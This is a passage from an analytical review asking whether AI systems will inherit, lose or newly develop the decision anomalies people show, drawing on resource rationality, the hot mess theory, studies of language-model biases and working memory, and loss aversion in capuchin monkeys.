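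His main example is that people overestimate the chance of terrorist attacks and shark attacks. Suppose an agent can't go through every possible outcome of an action, so it imagines a few at random and averages how good or bad they are. If it imagines outcomes as often as they really happen, a small sample will usually leave out a rare disaster. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, the chance that n imagined games all end well is (5/6)ⁿ. Making this chance small would take the agent a long time, since it needs 38 imagined games to get below one in a thousand and 51, the number Griffiths mentions, to get below one in ten thousand.

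A hurried agent does better if it imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility, ignoring the sign. If surviving a game of Russian roulette is worth 1 and dying is worth −1,000, the weights are 5/6 × 1, or about 0.8, and 1/6 × 1,000, or about 167. The agent will therefore imagine dying more than 99% of the time, so one or two samples are enough for it to notice the danger. The resulting estimate is biased, and the same agent will worry too much about sharks when it goes snorkelling. Griffiths thinks the bias is worth accepting because the estimate varies much less from one small sample to the next.

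Faster computers don't eliminate the shortage of computing power. In Omohundro's example, an agent has ten possible sensor readings and ten possible actions at each time step, so a full calculation takes roughly a hundred times as many operations for every extra time step the agent looks ahead. With a computer a thousand times faster, an agent that could plan ten time steps ahead could plan eleven.

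Omohundro and Arbital both accept that finite agents can only approximate the ideal. It is still disputed whether people could predict the remaining errors. Arbital argues that they could not, because an agent should be able to fix easily any error that humans can foresee. The roulette example challenges this view. Anyone who knows that an agent relies on a few samples can predict that it will give too much weight to extreme outcomes. The agent has no reason to correct this, since sampling without the bias would make its estimates erratic again.

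Still, the argument applies to fewer anomalies than it may seem to. Allais's problem takes only a few multiplications, which any computer can do. A defender could say that a shortcut saves effort only if the agent uses it without checking whether it needs to, so habits formed on hard problems carry over to easy ones. That seems plausible for people, but a machine with computation to spare could make the check with very little effort. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them, Griffiths agreed that not all suboptimal behaviour comes from limited computation.

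Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, comes closer to the human-limits reply. He traces the character of human intelligence to people having one lifetime to learn in, one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. Machines can escape all three limits. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers can also add hardware and copy what one system has learned into another. He concludes that AI systems without our limits may well lack traits we associate with human intelligence.

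People and computers can solve a Rubik's cube in very different ways, each suited to the solver's resources. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using memorized sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side. A computer can look up the shortest solution in an enormous table and never needs more than 20 moves, but its route has no stages that a person would recognize.

Together, Griffiths's two claims imply that any agent will take shortcuts, but that the kind of shortcut depends on which resources the agent is short of. As systems improve, their anomalies should disappear from problems that have become easy for them and appear on harder problems that they have only just begun to attempt, whatever text they learned from. The anomalies would look human only where a machine is short of the same resources as people.

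### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent, an idea he called the hot mess theory. Pursuing a single goal is a strong constraint because everything the agent does has to serve it. A thermostat can easily meet this constraint, but a system with thousands of abilities has far more ways to violate it.

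*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, makes the argument mathematically. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that it moves from one state to the next according to a rule. Systems that optimize a fixed goal have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. As a model gains abilities, it can pass through a wider range of states, and constraining it to optimize a fixed goal becomes harder. In a summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary.

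This is a good reason to think that coherence won't appear by accident, but developers don't pick systems at random. Programs that add numbers correctly are also a vanishingly small share of all possible programs, yet developers write them routinely. The case for coherent AI doesn't require a perfect optimizer either. Omohundro predicts only an approximate one, and the set of systems that come close to optimizing a goal need not have measure zero.

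Sohl-Dickstein's own evidence was a small survey, which Hägele and colleagues also describe. Four people each listed examples from a different category: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The judges were acquaintances of Sohl-Dickstein with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning.

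The judges were to rate intelligence by what an entity is capable of, ignoring how well it uses its abilities. The coherence question was worded in several ways: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Only the first wording is close to what expected utility theory means by coherence.

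To avoid steering the answers, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the judges his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and asked each judge about only one of the two qualities. He averaged the rankings. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence among living things (including people), among AI models, and among organizations. The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and they may not all have understood coherence the same way.

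Critics replied that the survey records impressions, and that a simple thing may seem coherent just because its behaviour is easy to sum up. In one example, a thermostat and a person each run the heating on a cold day with the window open. Both waste the same amount of heat, but the person seems disorganized while the thermostat seems to be doing its job, because nobody expects it to know about windows. A cleverer agent has more options, so its mistakes look more like self-sabotage.

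The pattern among organizations could also come from the way people make lists. An organization can become well known for being clever or for being single-minded. Those that are neither rarely come to mind, so a list of famous organizations will tend to show a trade-off between the two qualities even if none exists among organizations in general.

Other critics granted the trend but did not find it reassuring. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent organizations in the survey, yet its laws bind more than 300 million people. Sohl-Dickstein himself allowed for this, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. Developers and customers also want systems that get things done, so they select for effective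 capability and not for intelligence alone. A system could therefore overpower others while remaining inconsistent.

If the hot mess theory is right, more capable systems will be harder to describe as pursuing any one goal. The theory doesn't quite predict decision anomalies, because those are systematic, and disorder alone wouldn't make a system choose the certain million and then the 9% chance of five million more often than the reverse. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the trend might break down if sufficiently intelligent systems examined their own behaviour and made it more coherent, which is what Omohundro expects. Hägele and colleagues have since measured how much models' errors vary between attempts, but the critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this isn't what people normally mean by incoherence.

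### Anomalies that people don't have

Even if the human-limits reply is right about people, trained systems could still choose inconsistently, because neural networks may have anomalies that people lack. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found signs of this when they tested seven language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on twelve reasoning tasks from psychology. They gave each model every task ten times and recorded whether each wrong answer matched the known human bias. In one task, the Linda problem, people read a description of a woman and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk.

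The models' errors were mostly not the ones people make. GPT-4 made the human error in 4% of its answers and some other error in 15%. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the figures were 22% and 44%, and the other five models also made more non-human errors than human ones. Some answers contained faulty arithmetic or logic, while others had correct reasoning but the wrong conclusion. The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Three of the problems had a reworded version that people find easier, but the rewording made only one of them easier for most of the models.

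The contrast with people is probably less sharp than these numbers indicate. For each task, the researchers counted the well-known biased answer as the human-like error and every other mistake as non-human. But people also make arithmetic mistakes, and the study had no human participants to compare with the models. The tasks also test logic and probability, so they are more relevant to whether beliefs are coherent than to choices between gambles. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

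In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict such errors from the task models are trained to do, which is to predict text from the internet. They expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found the effect repeatedly. One task was to decode a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait,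 we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for the same sentence when the shift was 12.

These are failures of skill rather than inconsistent preferences, but one result comes close to a decision anomaly. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written as digits, 39% when written as lowercase words and 17% when written as words in alternating lowercase and capital letters. If a model with this weakness valued gambles by multiplying prizes by probabilities, its preferences could change with the typography. An experimenter would call that a framing effect, though few people would multiply differently because of typography. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people share most of the tendencies they found, to a lesser degree, but they did not test people on the same tasks.

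In a small test in the same paper, GPT-4 was asked to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of each of fifteen questions it had just answered wrongly. It rated every one a 1. A system that can't tell where it goes wrong would struggle to correct itself, even with full access to its own code. Fifteen answers from a 2023 model don't show that later systems have the same problem, but Omohundro's argument depends on those systems being able to recognize their mistakes.

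Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. On the letter-shifting task, o1 scored 92% for the most likely messages and 47% for the least likely. Both scores were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller than GPT-4's.

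Differences in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but they returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. Sometimes the only clear difference was in how much reasoning the model used. o1 was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, but the rarer version took far more reasoning tokens. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

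Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the particular scores are out of date. The more durable claim is that the pressures that shape a system leave traces in its behaviour, which become visible when the task is hard enough. Developers who change the training or the architecture may remove some of these oddities and introduce others. A catalogue of human biases would be a poor guide to the new ones, but an analysis of the training might be a better guide, since McCoy and colleagues worked out where the models would fail before they ran the tests. Their success is weak evidence against the view on Arbital that people won't be able to foresee the errors of advanced systems, although GPT-4 was hardly the kind of strongly optimized agent that view was about.

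### Where the arguments compete

Suppose developers find a decision anomaly in a new model and try two remedies. They retrain the model on text in which people choose consistently, and separately they let the original model do far more computation before each choice. The four arguments lead to different predictions about the results.

| Source of the anomaly | Likely form | Retraining on consistent choices | More computation per choice |
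|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Human | Removes it | Does little, unless the model checks its own answer |
| Limited computation | Human only if the shortage is the same | Does little | Removes it on that problem |
| Complexity | Disorderly | Helps only with the choices trained on | May help if the model averages many attempts |
| Novelty | Unfamiliar | Depends on the oddity | Depends on the oddity |

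So the evidence can't support all four equally. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that most of the models' errors were unlike human ones, which favours novelty over inheritance, at least for the tasks they used. If an anomaly disappears when only the training text changes, a shortage of computation did not cause it. Different anomalies in the same model could still have different sources. For example, a model might copy people's answers to Allais's problem but make mistakes with unusual capital letters for reasons unrelated to human error.

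The arguments also differ in how much they weaken the human-limits reply. The limited-computation argument contradicts it most directly, because the limit it describes is not specific to humans, but the familiar anomalies could still fade on easy problems. Under the inheritance argument, the original cause is human, but greater capability alone will not remove the effect. The novelty argument is consistent with the reply's account of people but makes the reply much less reassuring, since a system could lose every human anomaly and still be inconsistent.

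Comparing an old model with a new one will rarely settle which argument is right. The new model has usually been trained on different data, with more computation and a changed design, and any of these could explain why an anomaly has disappeared.

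## Limited working memory and limited computation

An experimenter can reduce people's spare working memory without changing anything else, usually by having them remember a string of letters or digits while they choose. Comparing successive AI models doesn't isolate memory in this way. If a shortage of working memory causes an anomaly, the anomaly should grow when people have to remember the string.

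### People choosing under a memory load

The results are mixed, even from a single laboratory. In *Framing effects under cognitive load*, Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson had people choose between keeping part of a stake for sure and gambling to keep or lose all of it. On half the trials, people also had to remember random letters. With or without the letters, they avoided risk when the wording stressed gains and sought it when the wording stressed losses. Remembering the letters made them gamble less overall but did not enlarge this framing effect.

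A later study from the same laboratory, *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice* (Hinson, Whitney and colleagues, 2019), got a different result. In it, 80 adults each made 80 hypothetical choices between a small sure amount and a gamble. People gambled more in the loss trials than in the gain trials, and this gap was 10 percentage points wider in a group that had to remember five letters than in a group with no load. The letters group also accepted worthwhile gambles less often, by 17 percentage points. Its members answered questions about the options less accurately, so they may not have taken in the options properly.

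This wasn't a clean test of framing, though, because most of the gain and loss trials offered different gambles rather than the same gamble in different words. Even a perfectly consistent agent could have gambled more often in one type of trial than in the other.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a much larger study, used conversation as the load. In it, 1,648 people chatted with a bot and then faced a standard decision problem. In the easy chat, the bot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the demanding chat, people had to follow a chain of comparisons (the fourth artist plays as many shows as the second, who plays twice as many as the first) and remember the fourth artist's details. People reported much more mental effort after the demanding chat.

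The table gives the size of each anomaly as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages. If half of one group picks an option, an h of 0.2 means about 60% of the other group picks it, and an h of 0.73 means about 83%. Status quo bias is the tendency to stay with whichever option the problem describes as the current one.

| Problem | h after an easy chat | h after a demanding chat |
|---|---|---|
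| Risky-choice framing (two plans, worded as gains or losses) | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Goal framing (travel, with or without a reminder about sustainability) | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Attribute framing (distance in miles or in minutes) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Status quo bias, dividing a budget | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Status quo bias, job offers | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Status quo bias, investments | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that load can strengthen framing effects but does not affect status quo bias. The evidence on framing is weaker than it looks. Only 177 people faced the risky-choice problem, or about 44 for each combination of chat and wording. At that size, the usual formula gives each h a standard error of about 0.21, roughly twice what the published confidence intervals imply. The rise in h from 0.21 to 0.73 is then about 1.7 standard errors, which could fairly easily happen by chance. One version of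 the goal problem contains an extra reminder, so a person who answers the two versions differently isn't necessarily inconsistent.

Pilli and Nallur also cite *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* (Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) as support, but that study found no relationship between people's memory capacity and how prone they were to framing. The researchers gave 425 North Americans three memory tasks and six framing problems, measuring their memory instead of putting it under load. The data were 3 to 10 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one.

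One theory that Bogdanov and colleagues discuss would explain this result. Each participant read only one version of a problem, so even people with good memories couldn't notice a conflict with the version they hadn't seen. Some studies find that when the same people see both versions, those with greater mental capacity answer more consistently. A language model that sees only one wording in a conversation can't notice the conflict either, however much text it can hold.

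A memory load does not seem to reduce the kind of consistency that the taxi rider lacks. Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load*, tested whether any utility function could fit people's choices. In an experiment first reported in their 2018 working paper of the same name, 178 students in Athens remembered either one digit or eight while they divided points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Each student did this 60 times at varying exchange rates, so they were very unlikely to look consistent by luck. Of 50,000 simulated students who chose at random, only two scored above 0.95 on an index where 1 is perfect consistency. Remembering eight digits made the real students worse at demanding reasoning tasks but had no detectable effect on their consistency.

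*Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2024) did find that people under load more often failed to choose a lottery that was better by any standard. They were also less likely to treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. This second failure matters for the independence axiom because people can see the conflict in Arbital's example only if they recognise that each gamble in the second pair is a 10% chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first.

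Their review of earlier work describes two experiments in which load clearly made people more cautious when one option was certain, but had no clear effect when both were risky. If load adds to the appeal of certainty in particular, it should push people towards the certain million in Allais's problem without changing their second choice, which would enlarge the anomaly. But a clear effect in one condition and an unclear one in another doesn't show that the two conditions differ, and in other experiments load made people bolder or had no effect on caution. One experiment found no change in loss aversion, and in another, load mostly seemed to make choices more random. Drichoutis and Nayga also cite an experiment in which people under load were more likely to anchor.

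Limited memory therefore looks like a partial cause at best. It may contribute to framing and anchoring, but there is little sign that it produces circular preferences, loss aversion or status quo bias, which even a system with perfect memory could have.

### How a shortage produces an anomaly

A person under load is one example of a bounded agent, which must approximate the best choice. Griffiths and the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder developed resource rationality into resource-rational analysis, a method for predicting what such an agent will do. The researcher lists the operations the agent can perform and how much time and computation each one takes, works out which procedure best balances accuracy against the resources it uses, and compares that procedure's mistakes with the mistakes people make. The method depends on accurate estimates of those resources, and a researcher who can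 adjust the estimates after seeing the data can make almost any bias look sensible.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to accept a gamble that pays $5 with a 99% chance and loses $1,000 with a 1% chance. On average the gamble loses $5.05. The agent can't do the sum, so it imagines ten outcomes, each as likely to come to mind as it is to happen, and accepts if their average is positive. The chance that none of the ten is the loss is

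0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

So about 90% of the time, the agent doesn't think of the loss and accepts a bad gamble. In the remaining cases, the loss makes up at least a tenth of its sample, and the gamble looks far worse than it is. These errors cancel out over many samples, but the agent usually gives the rare event no weight.

With 100 samples, the chance of missing the loss falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 it is below 1%. Going from 10 samples to 100 saves the agent about $2.72 per gamble on average, so it is worthwhile only if each extra sample costs less than about three cents. A person who takes a second to imagine each outcome might reasonably stop at ten, but a machine that can imagine a million outcomes for a cent should take many more samples, which would make this particular anomaly disappear.

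An agent that weights outcomes by probability times utility, as in the Russian roulette example, makes the opposite mistake. Here, counting utility in dollars, the loss has a weight of 10 and the win a weight of 4.95. The agent therefore samples the loss two thirds of the time, and ten samples miss it only about once in 60,000 gambles. Griffiths also describes a case where a bias towards good outcomes is useful. An agent planning a twenty-year career that can see only five years ahead does better if it overrates its chances, because otherwise it never starts on a path whose large reward comes later than that. So knowing that an agent is short of samples isn't enough to predict which way it will err.

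A shortage of memory or computation also doesn't automatically produce the anomalies that people have. Suppose an agent imagines one outcome of each gamble and picks the gamble with the better outcome, tossing a coin if they tie. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, it will take the risk 90% of the time, because that is how often it will imagine winning. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, it will usually imagine winning nothing from either, so it will take the second gamble only about half the time. This agent is inconsistent, but in the opposite direction from most people, who are more cautious when the alternative is certain.

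The economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed a different kind of shortage, in the precision with which the mind represents amounts of money. On their account, people register a sum roughly as they register the brightness of a lamp, with an error that grows in proportion to the sum. Someone with only a blurred impression of an amount does best to guess something closer to the amounts they usually meet. In a simplified version of the model, the agent's impression of a sum X is proportional to

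X^β,

where β is 1 if the impression is exact and smaller if it is noisy.

Suppose β = 0.8 and the agent can choose between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $22. Its impression of the sure amount is 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and its impression of the gamble is half of 22^0.8, or about 5.9, so it takes the $10. Suppose instead that it starts with $22 and must choose between a sure loss of $12 and a 50% chance of losing all $22. The possible final amounts are the same as before, but the sure loss registers as 12^0.8, or about 7.3, and the gamble as about 5.9, so the agent gambles. It shows a framing effect even though it values every dollar equally and has no feelings about losses. With β = 0.9, its impressions are sharp enough that it gambles in both cases, so the framing effect disappears.

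If a memory load blurs people's impressions of the amounts, this model would explain why framing effects sometimes grow under load. It would also support the human-limits reply, since a program that stores 22 as an exact number has no blur to correct for. It is less clear whether this holds for a neural network, which converts numbers into patterns of activity that may not be exact.

### What a transformer is short of

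Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, describes its central mechanism. The model keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the current position gives every earlier position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes an average of what the earlier positions contain, using those weights. This operation is called attention. If position j has the score s_j, its weight is

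exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all positions k).

A person may forget the first gamble while reading the second, but a transformer can access every prize and probability at each layer as long as the text remains in its context window.

The attention weights are a limited resource, however, because they must add up to one. Suppose a model must retrieve the current price of a product, and the current price scores 5 points higher than every outdated one. With 10 outdated prices in the text, the current price gets about 94% of the weight. With 1,000, it gets about 13%, and the average consists mostly of outdated prices. Real models perform better because training can widen the gap between the scores and each layer computes several sets of weights at once. But a longer text can still make an item harder to use, even though the item is still there.

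Sequential computation is limited too. A model with 80 layers can take at most 80 sequential steps before it produces a token, whether the question is the capital of France or the value of a five-stage lottery. Each layer does a great deal in parallel, but that doesn't help when every step needs the result of the last. To take more steps, the model has to write out its reasoning, which also serves as extra memory because each token it produces becomes part of the text. If it writes that 0.9 × 5 is 4.5, for example, it can start its next step from 4.5.

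### Memory tests on language models

Psychologists often test working memory with the n-back task, in which people see letters one at a time and report whether each matches the letter n places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT did worse as n increased, much as people do, and treated this as a capacity limit. Hu and Lewis objected in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) that weak models often gave answers that would have been right for a different n. A person who did that would have misunderstood the instructions rather than forgotten the letters.

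Gong checked for this in 15 older or smaller models, with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. The answers fitted some other n better in only 14 of 90 cases, but performance still declined steeply as n increased. The median d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. Most of the errors involved lures, which are letters that had appeared at nearly the right distance. At 2-back, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of the lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

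All the letters were still in the text, so Gong looked inside the models for the cause. When a model missed a true match, its attention had usually gone to the right letter. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell true matches from lures almost perfectly, although the model's answers barely distinguished them. Gong then altered that activity. Sharpening the attention weights raised d′ by only about 0.05, but partly erasing the identity of the irrelevant letters raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, this erasure raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38.

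So the models had found the right item, but the contents of other items interfered with the decision. Some psychologists explain human memory limits in the same way, so this interference is a good candidate for an analogue of the human cause. A model with this weakness could attend to the correct prize, and the other gamble's prize could still affect its answer.

Similar scores can hide large differences between models and people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with human data. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. On the n-back task, the models wrongly reported matches for lures, as people do, but they also did so for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The models can store thousands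 of tokens, so a lack of storage doesn't explain their failures to reverse three digits.

On short lists, the best models of 2026 don't have even these problems. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten, including n-back and backward recall. Every model recalled 20 digits in order, while the people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to behave like people with limited memories usually didn't make their scores much more human.

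Longer tasks have exposed more interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items, similar to a patient's changing blood pressure readings, and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The models usually erred by giving an outdated value. Accuracy fell with more updates even when the length of the text stayed constant, and telling the models to ignore old values barely helped. Larger models resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not. The study tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may tolerate many more updates. An agent that confuses an old price with a new one could accept a trade it would otherwise refuse.

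All these tests leave the information in the text. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could hold something in mind without writing it down. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, 2, and so on. If a model had picked a number each time, its rates of answering yes to the ten questions should add up to 1. For most models they added up to nearly 0, because the model almost always answered no.

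In another game, a model had to think of an object and answer questions about how it compared with other things. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of its games reached 250 questions without a contradiction. A model might say that its object was heavier than an elephant and later that it was lighter than a cat. The model had apparently never settled on an object and was working out each answer from the conversation so far. If a model constructed its preferences this way, they could become circular, and the risk would grow with the number of choices it made. This limit differs from the human one, because people can silently hold a small amount of information in mind, which would prevent this failure.

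### Whether better memory changes the choices

Written reasoning can fix some of these failures. In a third task, Huang and colleagues asked models to pick four numbers silently and follow a series of instructions for rearranging and discarding them. Followed correctly, the instructions always leave two matching numbers. Without written reasoning, no model got a match in more than 26% of trials, and most were close to zero. Reasoning models could write the numbers down instead of storing them silently. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 97% of the time, but o4-mini succeeded only 36% of the time.

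That improvement was on a memory task. None of the memory studies described here also had the models choose between gambles, so they don't show whether a model that remembers better chooses more consistently. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses a method similar to the human experiments, giving models a second task at the same time, but it measures how well they understand sentences.

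Pilli and Nallur also gave their decision problems to language models, and the results offer some indirect evidence. GPT-4.1's input contained the whole problem, which was only a few sentences long. With a minimal instruction to act as a study participant, its risky-choice framing effect after the easy chat had an h of 1.77, which is like the gap between 11% and 89% and far larger than the human effect of 0.21. GPT-4.1 still made biased choices when it received only the problem, with no chat or role to play. A shortage of memory is a poor explanation for an effect this large on a text this short. Imitation is a better one, and Pilli and Nallur point out that these problems are common in existing datasets.

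The demanding chat changed GPT-4.1's answers differently from people's. The model's risky-choice framing effect grew to 2.45, while its goal framing effect shrank slightly and its status quo bias in the budget problem fell from 1.50 to 0.89. A demanding chat is also a different prompt, so even a change in the human direction would not show that the model was short of working memory.

A better test would change a model's memory and leave the wording of the problem alone. Wang and colleagues built a tool that could do this by letting a model read the material once, keep at most four short notes, and answer from the notes. Researchers could give a model Allais's problems with and without this restriction, or use Gong's method to erase the irrelevant amounts from its internal activity. Either would isolate memory better than letting the model reason for longer, which also gives it more computation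 and more chance to recognise a famous problem. Researchers would have to examine the direction of the errors as well as their number. A model that has lost a probability from memory will make more mistakes of every kind, so only an increase in the human pattern, choosing the certain million in the first problem and the 9% chance of five million in the second, would suggest that reduced memory had produced the anomaly.

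## Evolved heuristics and their imitation from human text

Omohundro and Kaura discuss evolved heuristics more than any other cause. A neural network has no ancestors that had to find food or avoid predators, but it could still come to choose as evolved creatures do. It could copy the choices that people describe in its training text, or it could learn the same heuristics independently if its data or tasks resemble the conditions that make them useful. Imitation would leave the human-limits reply half right, since the original cause would still be human. Learning the heuristics independently would weaken the reply further, because the cause would then lie in a problem that people and machines share.

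### Loss aversion in capuchin monkeys

Loss aversion may be very old. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos gave capuchin monkeys metal tokens to spend on pieces of apple. Capuchins and humans last shared an ancestor about 40 million years ago, and these monkeys were new to trading. For each token, a monkey chose between two traders, each holding out a dish with one or two pieces. The chosen trader took the token and sometimes added or removed a piece before handing over the food. Five monkeys took part in the main experiments. The table pools 60 trades by each monkey, after its choices had settled.

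| Experiment | Trader who shows one piece | Trader who shows two pieces | Trades with the trader who shows one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives one | Gives one or two, with equal chances | 13% |
| 2 | Gives one or two, with equal chances | Gives one or two, with equal chances | 71% |
| 3 | Gives one | Gives one | 79% |

In the first experiment, the monkeys sensibly favoured the trader who gave more apple on average. In the second, both traders gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred a possible bonus to a possible deduction. This is a framing effect, because only the presentation differed.

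The case for loss aversion takes another step. Write L for how much a monkey minds losing a piece it has seen, and G for how much it likes gaining one. In the second experiment, the trader who shows one piece offers half a chance of a gain and spares the monkey half a chance of a loss, which is an advantage of ½G + ½L. In the third, that trader spares the monkey a certain loss, an advantage of L. The monkeys' preference was stronger in the third experiment, which suggests that

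L > ½G + ½L, and therefore L > G.

That inference depends on the gap between 71% and 79%, which was statistically significant for the five monkeys together but not for any one of them. Every monkey also did the third experiment after the second, so extra practice might have strengthened a preference it already had.

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) dispute the whole interpretation. After three experiments with monkeys and people, they attribute the original capuchin results to differences in how long the animals waited for their food. A trader who removes a piece probably takes a little longer to hand over the rest. This explanation fits the third of the original experiments easily, since only one trader changed the contents of the dish, but it fits the second less well, because both traders changed the dish half the time.

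Capuchins don't share every human bias. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes four experiments in which the monkeys understood which foods cost more, but learning a food's price did not make them like it more.

*Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of research on animals and risk, points out that a bias shared by monkeys and people might have appeared early in primate evolution or evolved independently in separate lineages. The second possibility is more relevant to AI. If unrelated animals keep developing the same bias, the problems they face may favour it, and an artificial learner with similar problems could develop it too.

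Either history counts against Omohundro's claim that irrationalities appear only in situations that were rare during evolution, because monkeys gain and lose food every day. If they are loss-averse, the bias was probably useful or at least did little harm. For an animal close to starvation, for example, losing a day's food could be fatal, while an extra day's food would help only a little. An AI system with no threshold like starvation would not benefit from the bias, so this part of the human-limits reply could hold even if Omohundro's explanation is wrong.

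### Decision by sampling

In 2006, the psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a rival account, called decision by sampling, in which people pick up loss aversion from their surroundings. According to this theory, people have no fixed internal scale for the value of money. To judge an amount, a person compares it with a few others, either remembered or present in the problem, and counts how many it exceeds. Its value is its rank in that sample.

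Suppose, with invented figures, that someone remembers these ten payments and ten receipts:

- Payments: $3, $5, $8, $12, $20, $30, $45, $90, $300, $1,200
- Receipts: $10, $25, $40, $80, $150, $300, $600, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000

A loss of $50 exceeds seven of the ten payments, so it feels fairly large and counts for 0.7. A gain of $50 exceeds only three of the ten receipts, so it counts for 0.3. The ratio corresponds to a lambda of about 2.3. This person has no inborn dislike of losses; the asymmetry arises because people tend to make many small payments and receive fewer, larger sums.

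The capuchin experiments don't rule this theory out. Chen and colleagues argue that because their monkeys had no experience of money, loss aversion may be innate. But the monkeys were adults, mostly seven or eight years old, and had seen food appear and disappear all their lives.

If loss aversion is innate, a neural network can acquire it only by imitating people who have it. If decision by sampling is right, a network that compares amounts in a similar way could become loss-averse from price lists and payslips, even if every loss-averse choice were removed from its training data.

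### Pretraining against instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come mainly from pretraining, as the inheritance argument holds. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had released the training data and tuned each model on a different set of instructions. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant, while T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

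Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model separately on each instruction set. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of twelve models. If biases come from pretraining, they should be similar among models with the same base, rather than among models tuned on the same instructions, as they would be if the instructions caused them. To save computation, the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

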